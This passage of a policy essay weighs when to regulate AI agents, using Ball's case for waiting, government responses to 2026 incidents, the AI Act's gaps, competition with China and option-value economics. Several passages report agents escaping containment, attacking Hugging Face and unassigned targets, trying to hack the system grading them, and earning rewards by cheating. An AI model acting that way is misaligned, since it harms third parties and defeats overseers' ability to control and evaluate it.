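Ball's second condition was met through poor control by closed developers, which he had thought unlikely because developers can monitor and ban customers. In July, however, the companies' own tests went wrong without any customer misuse, and about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board the company had not approved.

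Anthropic blamed its own incidents on a containment failure and two faults in its models' behavior, one of which was the reckless pursuit of a narrow goal. It also found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of those may be trivial, but the number is hard to reconcile with Ball's description of close monitoring.

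Open models caused none of these breaches, though they featured in two of Ball's four routes to disaster. Hugging Face stopped the largest breach with the help of an open model from China, two days after detecting it. A single case proves little, but this one supports Ball's later worry that early rules could suppress open models before anyone knows what they are good for.

### How fast governments reacted

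Ball was largely right about his third condition, because governments were not indifferent. Their options depended heavily on the laws they had already passed.

The European Commission was the best equipped to act. On 2 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until then the office could engage with developers only informally. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public. By 1 September the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

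News came out in October that the AI Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal proceedings could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The proceedings would then begin five to six months after the attack, slightly sooner than the 6 to 18 months that Ball allowed.

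The United States reacted sooner, before the summer's incidents, but had no statute to use. The White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model with no legal authority to block it and no thresholds for doing so (Transformer, *Government control of AI has begun*). On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release new models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). The order explicitly did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls this clause the most important in the order.

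Ball thinks the country ended up with mandatory licensing. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), for the Foundation for American Innovation, he wrote on 26 June that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved.

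No federal law required OpenAI to disclose its incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. Yet *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from that year, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

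Britain had expertise but no new law. Its AI Security Institute documented a separate incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5. But in the autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), he reasoned that Britain lacks the power and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop frontier language models there. This is a weak argument against a law on agents, since an agent running in another country can still break into a British company. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the health portal breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tougher rules.

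Ball had expected evidence of danger to lead to a better law. In the United States, it led to quick restrictions that nobody could interpret. A small company with no contacts in Washington would probably find those harder to deal with than a published rule. The EU could demand answers because its legislators had started work in 2021. A government that waits has time to react, but it may have to improvise if it hasn't built legal powers in the meantime.

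### The AI Act as a test of early law

The AI Act is the best available example of a law written too soon for agents, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that it fits them badly. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on the use its provider intends. A general-purpose agent has no single intended use, so a provider might avoid most of the Act's duties through its description of the agent alone. The Commission tried to close this gap with draft guidelines in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider rules out risky uses in all its instructions and contracts, and a bare disclaimer is not enough.

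An agent in the high-risk category must be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is much harder to define for an agent told to run a shop than for software that recognises images, where each picture has a correct label. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closest to what matters, though developers struggle to achieve it. They also find that agents make it less clear how work is divided between national authorities and the AI Office, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

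LawAI describes further gaps that the summer's incidents exposed. Developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property could plausibly describe the Hugging Face incident, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts.

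The Act may also fail to cover models that a company never sells. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI argues that OpenAI probably had a duty to report the attack because it also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly on 9 July, the day the attack began. If the attack had used only the internal model, OpenAI might not have had to report it to the EU. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no report about RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption puts both companies' tests outside the Commission's authority.

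All of this supports Ball and Leicht, but a later law has much the same problem. In 2025 California passed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047. By then legislators knew more about AI, and Ball himself supported the bill. LawAI finds that under SB 53 a developer must report a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. The category for catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An agent that escapes and hacks a company will often fall outside the law, and the state's governor has since ordered officials to propose a wider definition. Waiting another year or so did not help legislators foresee what happened in 2026.

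The parts of the AI Act that have worked best contain little about technology. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and it can fine a company just for refusing. Those powers are useful whether the problem involves a chatbot, an agent or something else. The Act also left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which suits agents better than the Act's older provisions. Companies that sign the code must consider whether their models could escape human control or carry out cyberattacks, and test them with the tools an agent would use.

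The Act has also locked Europe in less firmly than Ball's argument suggests. In June 2026 legislators postponed its duties for high-risk systems and clarified who is responsible when a customer uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. But they kept the division between models and systems that causes the trouble over incident reports. A law's details seem easier to correct than its basic design. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that policymakers need to change course, "and soon", which offers little support for delay.

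### How much of the case survives

The argument against detailed technical rules has held up well. Training thresholds, lists of intended uses and definitions of harm have all become outdated, sometimes within a year or two. The claims about start-ups and lost experiments are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly prediction.

The argument against acting at all is much weaker when applied to the companies that build the most capable models, and advocates of waiting don't make it. Leicht opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, and he supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and outside evaluations because they make sense whatever form AI takes. He also concedes that by the time anyone is sure a new kind of AI deserves attention, it may be too late.

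For agents that serve customers, the case for waiting is stronger than the 2026 headlines suggest. MacCarthy and Beier stress that the incidents they discuss happened in research and testing, before any commercial release, so those incidents reveal very little about agents that pay invoices. A lawmaker who wants to restrict such agents needs other evidence, such as how the harm an error does to the firm compares with the harm it does to everyone else.

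Ball's own position has changed considerably since 2024. He backed SB 53 because he was impressed by new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. By June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, he was proposing that the government regulate AI companies instead of individual models. Government-certified independent auditors would check each company against its own published safety framework, according to SmarterX. This would suit the problems of 2026 better than a rule triggered by a product's release, because auditors could also examine internal tests. But a company with an undemanding framework would pass easily unless the government set a minimum standard.

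## Testing the case for acting early

Advocates of early rules tend to present four arguments as one. Each depends on different facts and supports a different kind of rule, so a lawmaker can accept one and reject the others.

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Restoring human review costs much more than keeping it, and the cost rises faster than lawmakers can act |
| Lead time | Regulators need longer to prepare than a visible danger would give them |
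| Irreversibility | Some harms are permanent, and a rule made now would prevent them |
| Collective action | Firms would keep human review, or slow down, if their rivals had to do the same |

### Entrenchment: what it costs to bring reviewers back

Suppose the firm that pays 10,000 invoices a month stops checking them, and a later law requires it to start again. At three minutes each, the checks take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time clerks. If recruiting and training each clerk costs $10,000, the firm pays $30,000, which is what it saved in a single month without the checks, so the expense would hardly lock it into automation.

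The larger costs come from what the firm builds after the clerks leave. If it now pays 100,000 invoices a month, it needs about 31 clerks at once to check them. It may also have promised its suppliers payment within minutes, which it cannot do if a person has to check each invoice first. A check still costs $3, but the firm also loses any business that depended on unchecked payments.

Moves to automate or use fewer staff have sometimes been reversed quickly, and sometimes slowly. In July 2013 a freight train left parked by its only operator rolled downhill into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Seventeen days later, the government ordered two-person crews for trains carrying dangerous goods. In 2006 activists showed how to tamper with Dutch voting machines, and within two years Dutch voters were using paper ballots again. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that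 its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service staff, and a year later it was recruiting people for that work again.

Leaded petrol, from Collingridge's example of the car, took much longer to remove. American regulators began phasing it down in the 1970s but did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. The two-person airliner cockpit also became entrenched, though without obvious harm. Airlines began dropping the flight engineer from new jets in the 1980s, and manufacturers stopped building a workstation for one. Two-person crews have a good safety record, so no regulator has needed to reverse the change, but doing so would mean redesigning the aircraft.

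Reversals were quick where the old way of working had survived. Other railways still ran two-person crews, and Dutch polling stations still had staff. Leaded petrol lasted because engines and refineries everywhere depended on it.

By this standard, agents are not deeply entrenched yet. Anthropic could restore approval requests in Claude Code with a software update, though developers who run several agents at once would lose a lot of time. Most payment agents are still in pilots. The case for acting early is plausible, but there is little evidence on how much it costs a firm to restore review after several years without it. The case is stronger for requiring firms to keep a working approval step, and people who know how to use it, than for requiring them to review everything now.

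### Lead time: preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building up their ability to regulate well. Their argument rests on five assumptions. First, transformative AI, which could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within about ten years. Second, its benefits probably outweigh its risks. Third, nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it. Fourth, its military uses mean that it will eventually need some governance. Fifth, capable institutions take so long to build that if a government waits for certainty, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

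They recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, and legal definitions that regulators can update without a new statute. They also want governments to build the capacity to test models before release. They say all this would place "negligible burdens" on AI companies, with taxpayers paying most of the cost. That seems to understate the burden of mandatory testing, which could delay a release, but it is fair for the other measures.

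The events of 2026 support this argument well, since the European Commission already had powers to act and the White House had to improvise. Preparation is also fairly cheap. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year.

Congress would also have to prepare. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls Congress "unprepared" and proposes a bipartisan commission, citing those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September 11. The 9/11 Commission reported about 20 months after Congress created it. At that pace, an AI commission started in January 2027 would report in September 2028, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months. Baird therefore wants some steps taken right away, including placing independent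 reviewers inside AI companies.

In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress prefers a committee drawn from both houses. It is particularly concerned about automated AI research, and calls the potential threat "significant and time-sensitive enough for Congress to act decisively". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI is improving itself.

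The lead-time argument is the best supported of the four and the least demanding. It justifies hiring staff and giving them access and legal powers, but it doesn't show that they should restrict anything yet. Most advocates of waiting could accept it, and Leicht already supports several of these measures.

### Irreversibility: harms that nobody can undo

Nobody can recall an AI model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that testing models before release comes too late for this reason. Even a model its developer never intends to sell can leak or be stolen. The think tank cites Meta's LLaMA, which became public without Meta's consent.

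Developers also publish weights deliberately. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes how the Chinese company Moonshot posted those of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. British and American government testers had already set the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its own safeguards did not stop it from trying. Anyone can now keep a copy of the model and try to use it against a real company. The test does not show that it could break into a well-run one, because nobody was defending the simulated network.

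The release of Kimi K3 is good evidence of permanence, but poor evidence that an early American rule would have helped, because American law does not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. American rules can delay when the most dangerous abilities first appear anywhere. But according to Epoch AI, the most capable open models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026.

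The feared harm from automated AI research is losing control of systems that have built their own successors. This would be irreversible, but it has not happened, and the case for preventing it relies on forecasts. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. In response, it recommends "low-regret" measures, which are worth having even if the danger turns out to be smaller than people fear.

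Delay can also do permanent harm. Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, who argues for slowing AI down, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a slowdown will cause deaths that no later law can reverse. Irreversibility therefore favours rules aimed at the few activities that could go permanently wrong, with as little delay as possible to everything else, rather than early rules in general.

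### Collective action: what a firm can afford to do alone

A careful company may lose business to a less careful one, as the race model showed. The Centre for Future Generations cites the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. It says engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that a cautious car would look worse than its competitors.

AI companies say they are in this position. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Stephen Downes, in his commentary on Amodei's September essay, quotes Anthropic as saying that if one company paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is".

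Signing a statement takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of what a company would give up. Anthropic's voluntary sacrifices, which include delaying a training run by six weeks, are more informative. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during it. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks his estimate is slightly too low. Even so, it fits the argument that what a company is willing to do alone makes little difference.

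Amodei also describes a force in the other direction, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and that those companies become much more interested in the practices once a few recruits have done so. This is his own account, but it is believable for practices that take little time or money to adopt. Feedback from recruits would probably not persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

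The argument is weaker for agents that serve customers. The invoice firm in the earlier example would drop its check even if it had no rivals, so the reason to regulate it is the loss to its suppliers and customers. Collective action matters only for firms that would prefer to keep checking, and there is little evidence on how many do.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei's position on timing has changed a good deal. In 2023 and 2024, he thought it was too early for detailed law. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that such a law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks. His evidence came from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that when requirements are fixed, those that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their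 tests and report incidents, including California's SB 53.

By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of what Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could do in cybersecurity. He proposed something like the regulation of aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block an unsafe release. He accepted that stricter measures might be necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but advised against adopting them before the evidence supported them.

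Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted to slow the whole industry. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system grading them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

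By pacing he means that companies go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, while outsiders confirm that they have. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, much as banks sometimes have government supervisors working among their staff. Anthropic has already committed to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, since some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
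3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

For a lawmaker, the most useful part of the essay is its answer to the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. Amodei agrees that 2023 was too early for a pause to make much sense, because the models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone. Studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

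His botnet forecast is the weakest part of his case. He gives no calculation for it, and he acknowledges that the real attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The claim that AI is speeding up has better support, including METR's finding that time horizons now double every few months. The change between his two essays is some evidence for the lead-time argument, because a considered proposal from someone with inside knowledge became outdated within a summer.

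### Would early rules hand the lead to China?

The main objection to slowing American developers is that Chinese developers would catch up. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) presents Congress with a choice between constraining the pace of AI and strengthening American leadership.

Most estimates put the American lead at six to nine months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally estimated about six months. Dan Wang's November piece for Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, puts the lead at six to nine months.

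The size of the lead, however, depends on the measure. Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models, according to Caixin Global (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding. But the government cyber tests that month, which are the better guide for national security, put Kimi K3 well behind.

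A rule reduces America's lead over China only if it slows the development of models. Requiring a person to approve large payments would not slow development. It might slow adoption, but a Chinese agent that pays bills for an American firm would have to follow the same rule. Competition with China is therefore a serious argument for delaying limits on training and automated research, but not for delaying every rule.

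How much of its lead over China the United States would lose by slowing down depends on more than the length of the delay. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, and says the gap is widening. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to become competitive. Chinese developers have also kept up partly through distillation, training models on the outputs of stronger ones, so slower American progress would give them less to copy. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Still, nobody can say how much an American slowdown would also slow China.

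### Amodei and the AI Futures Project on slowing at home

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the American lead is well under a year. If China kept to its present pace, the United States would lose its lead before gaining the time he wants. He relies on tighter export controls to widen the lead. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

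Lifland thinks this falls far short. He reads Amodei's November essay as implying that slowing down at home could make the risks very small, though he notes that Amodei never says so outright. Lifland thinks that would take "many years of slowdown", so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

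Amodei and Lifland mostly disagree about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If a year or two is enough, a domestic slowdown combined with export controls might work. If it takes a decade, no plausible lead over China will be long enough. Neither has strong evidence for his figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A problem with Lifland's pause is that it would use up part of that lead before China had promised anything in return.

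Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued almost the opposite of Lifland. In May 2026 he said the United States and China would set up some kind of AI safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, Axios reports. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, and the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements. The talks have produced no known limit on the pace of development, so lawmakers cannot yet count on one.

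*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a better forum than a group of democracies because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. That order makes sense for limits on the pace of AI research, but much less sense for rules on invoice agents, which Britain can enforce without other countries' agreement.

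### Do early rules protect the leading companies?

Critics also suspect the motives of the companies asking for regulation. Trent (2026) says in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", and an opinion piece in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that would cement its dominance. Karpf's criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is harder to dismiss because he supports regulation and agrees that the commercial race is dangerous. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself.

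The critics can find some support in Amodei's own words. He writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The collective action argument predicts that a careful company would want this, but a company hoping to stay ahead would want it too.

Whether a rule protects incumbents depends largely on whether its costs are fixed or rise with volume. Suppose an agent needs a certificate that costs $200,000 a year. A provider that handles 10 million invoices a year pays two cents for each, while a start-up with 100,000 invoices pays $2. A $3 human check costs both the same per invoice. A lawmaker who worries about competition should therefore prefer human approval requirements to expensive certificates, or exempt small providers from the certificates.

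Amodei's proposals partly answer Karpf's objection. The mandatory tests would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which few start-ups reach, and he wants safeguards against political favouritism when the government blocks a release. His rivals' reaction is also some evidence in his favour. Trent notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with him within hours, and they would have had reason to object if pacing protected only Anthropic. But all three run large AI companies, and a common speed limit could protect the whole group from newcomers. A limit set by an agency that has heard from smaller developers and customers would answer the objection better than one negotiated by the leading companies.

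## Calculating what a year of waiting is worth

Advocates of waiting expect a later rule to be better informed, while advocates of acting early expect it to be weaker or too late. Both can be right, so lawmakers have to compare what they would learn from a year of delay with what would be lost by waiting. Economists developed a method for this kind of choice in 1974 while studying forests and roads.

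### Option value

A government that leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but it can't undo the clearing. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that if the government expects to learn more about the forest's value, clearing it now has to bring in more than a comparison of average benefits would require. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

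The option value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by delaying a choice until more is known. A guide to cost-benefit analysis, the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the best commitment available today. For a rule on AI agents, the possible commitments are a permanent rule and no rule at all, so

*option value = W − max(R, 0)*

where *W* is the expected gain from waiting, *R* is the expected gain from a permanent rule now, and 0 is the gain from never having a rule. If the result is negative, the permanent rule is better than waiting. Delay has to teach something for this to work. If nobody can resolve the uncertainty, the OECD notes, "there is nothing to be gained by delay".

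### A two-year example

Suppose AI agents in a small country pay bills without human review, and lawmakers are considering whether to require human approval. Wrong payments do either $4 million or $40 million of harm a year, with equal odds. The requirement would prevent 80% of the harm and cost *c* million dollars a year. After one year, officials learn the true level of harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore harm and costs after the second year and value a dollar next year the same as a dollar now.

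Average harm is $22 million a year, so the rule prevents $17.6 million on average. It prevents $32 million if harm is high but only $3.2 million if harm is low. At any cost between those two figures, lawmakers would want the rule in the second year only if harm turned out to be high. They have three choices:

- A permanent rule now gains 2(17.6 − *c*).
- Waiting gains nothing in the first year and 0.5(32 − *c*) in the second, because there is a 50% chance that lawmakers will want the rule.
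- A repealable rule now gains (17.6 − *c*) in the first year and 0.5(32 − *c*) in the second.

| Yearly cost of the rule ($ million) | Permanent rule now | Waiting | Repealable rule now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.2 | 11.0 | **18.6** |
| 16 | 3.2 | 8.0 | **9.6** |
| 20 | −4.8 | **6.0** | 3.6 |

At a cost of $16 million, the permanent rule gains $3.2 million, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting gains $8 million, so its option value is the difference, $4.8 million. The permanent rule is better than waiting only if it costs less than $12.8 million a year.

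Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates Arrow and Fisher's result in a form that explains this limit. Applied to rules, and without discounting, it means that lawmakers should make a permanent rule now only if

*g > q × r*

where *g* is the rule's expected gain in the first year, *q* is the chance that they will later regret it, and *r* is what they lose by being stuck with it. At $16 million, *g* is 1.6, *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 12.8, so the rule fails the test by a wide margin.

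If the rule can be repealed, the right-hand side of that comparison is zero, so adopting the rule now is better than waiting whenever its expected gain in the first year is positive. Here, that means whenever the rule costs less than $17.6 million in that year. Uncertainty about the harm is then no reason to wait. At $20 million, waiting is better, but only because the rule would cost more in its first year than the harm it is expected to prevent.

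However, repeal has to be a real possibility. *Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)*, which models how companies adopt AI, stresses that a later choice counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to make it. At $16 million, the repealable rule is better than waiting only if lawmakers are at least 75% likely to repeal it when harm turns out to be low. Dean Ball's warning that regulation creates path dependency is partly a claim that such a repeal is unlikely. An expiry date would make it more likely, because the rule would end unless lawmakers renewed it.

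### If a late rule works less well

The calculation so far assumes that a rule made next year works as well as one made today. Entrenchment may make the later rule less effective. Suppose firms spend the year dismissing reviewers and promising suppliers instant payment, and a late rule then prevents only 40% of the harm. If harm is high, the late rule prevents $16 million of it instead of $32 million.

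Waiting is now worth $3 million if the rule costs $10 million, and nothing if it costs $16 million or $20 million, because lawmakers would gain nothing by adopting it. The repealable rule is still worth $9.6 million at a cost of $16 million and $3.6 million at a cost of $20 million, so it becomes the best choice in both cases. At $16 million, even a permanent rule is better than waiting.

A much smaller loss of effectiveness can also change the answer. At $20 million, acting now is the better choice if a late rule would prevent less than 68% of the harm.

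Lawmakers might also keep the later choice open by requiring firms only to maintain a working approval step, without using it on every payment. A late rule could then still prevent 80% of the harm. At $20 million, this would be better than either waiting or imposing the full rule now, as long as maintaining the step cost less than $2.4 million. Winter and Bullock make a similar argument for preparing regulators early.

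The OECD finds the same difficulty in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but warming during a delay may also be irreversible. In climate models, waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026). Slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action.

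### If the rule stops officials learning

An early rule can also prevent officials from getting the information that would justify changing it. If the approval requirement hid the true harm completely, officials would start the second year with the same odds as the first. At $16 million, the repealable rule would then gain only $3.2 million, compared with $8 million for waiting. The repealable rule is the better choice only if it has at least a 75% chance of revealing the harm.

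*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives a historical example. In the 1950s researchers were developing dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs, before anyone had properly tried the alternatives. Light water reactors came to dominate, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for safety or efficiency.

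An approval requirement for agents need not have this effect. If firms record what their reviewers refuse, officials can see some of the payments that agents would otherwise have made. Officials would see much less under a ban on unsupervised agents. Lawmakers could also apply a rule to only some firms. In the example, a $16 million rule that covered half of all payments would gain $0.8 million in the first year, while officials learned from the other half how much harm agents do. Its total gain would be $8.8 million, better than waiting and far better than a full rule from which officials learned nothing.

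### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

One year rarely settles how dangerous a technology is, and *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a slower kind of learning. Each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and they will do more damage the more capable it has become. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming, and they learn this at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology.

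A sector should adopt the new technology when

*gain this year > μ × λ × η × L*

where *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is the loss if it could not. As in the test for a permanent rule, the decision-maker compares an immediate gain with the expected cost of being stuck. This time, though, the irreversible step is adopting the technology rather than regulating it.

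In the numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%. A year without a disaster lowers *μ* only to 19.2%, and 20 years lower it to about 8%. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The first is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. At the example's discount rate of 4% a year, a permanent yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first-year value, while one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times. The second is that faster growth puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them.

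The result depends on the damage being large. If a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the value the technology produces there, faster progress justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

The example's figures of 40 and 60 years are a poor guide to AI agents. Its new technology starts out no better than the old one, so sectors lose little by waiting at first, whereas an agent that pays invoices unchecked saves money immediately. The slower path also depends heavily on the 3.8% growth rate being so close to the 4% discount rate.

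The more useful result for a lawmaker is about which sectors should wait. Like the firm in the invoice example, firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since the sector that could harm society most may risk little of its own money. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler policy can still improve on leaving firms alone. Under this policy, the government keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the others choose freely.

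### Gans's case for learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption and gets a very different answer. In its model, officials discover harm only when people use AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but also does damage of 3 per period if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 40%. If officials could learn nothing, they should forbid it, because a period of use loses 0.2 on average. But a period of full use shows whether it is harmful. If adoption is reversible, officials can then withdraw harmful AI and keep harmless AI, which gives an expected gain of 0.6 in the second period. This gain exceeds the expected loss in the first period, so they should allow it. The same holds for any chance of harm up to 50%, compared with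 33% without learning.

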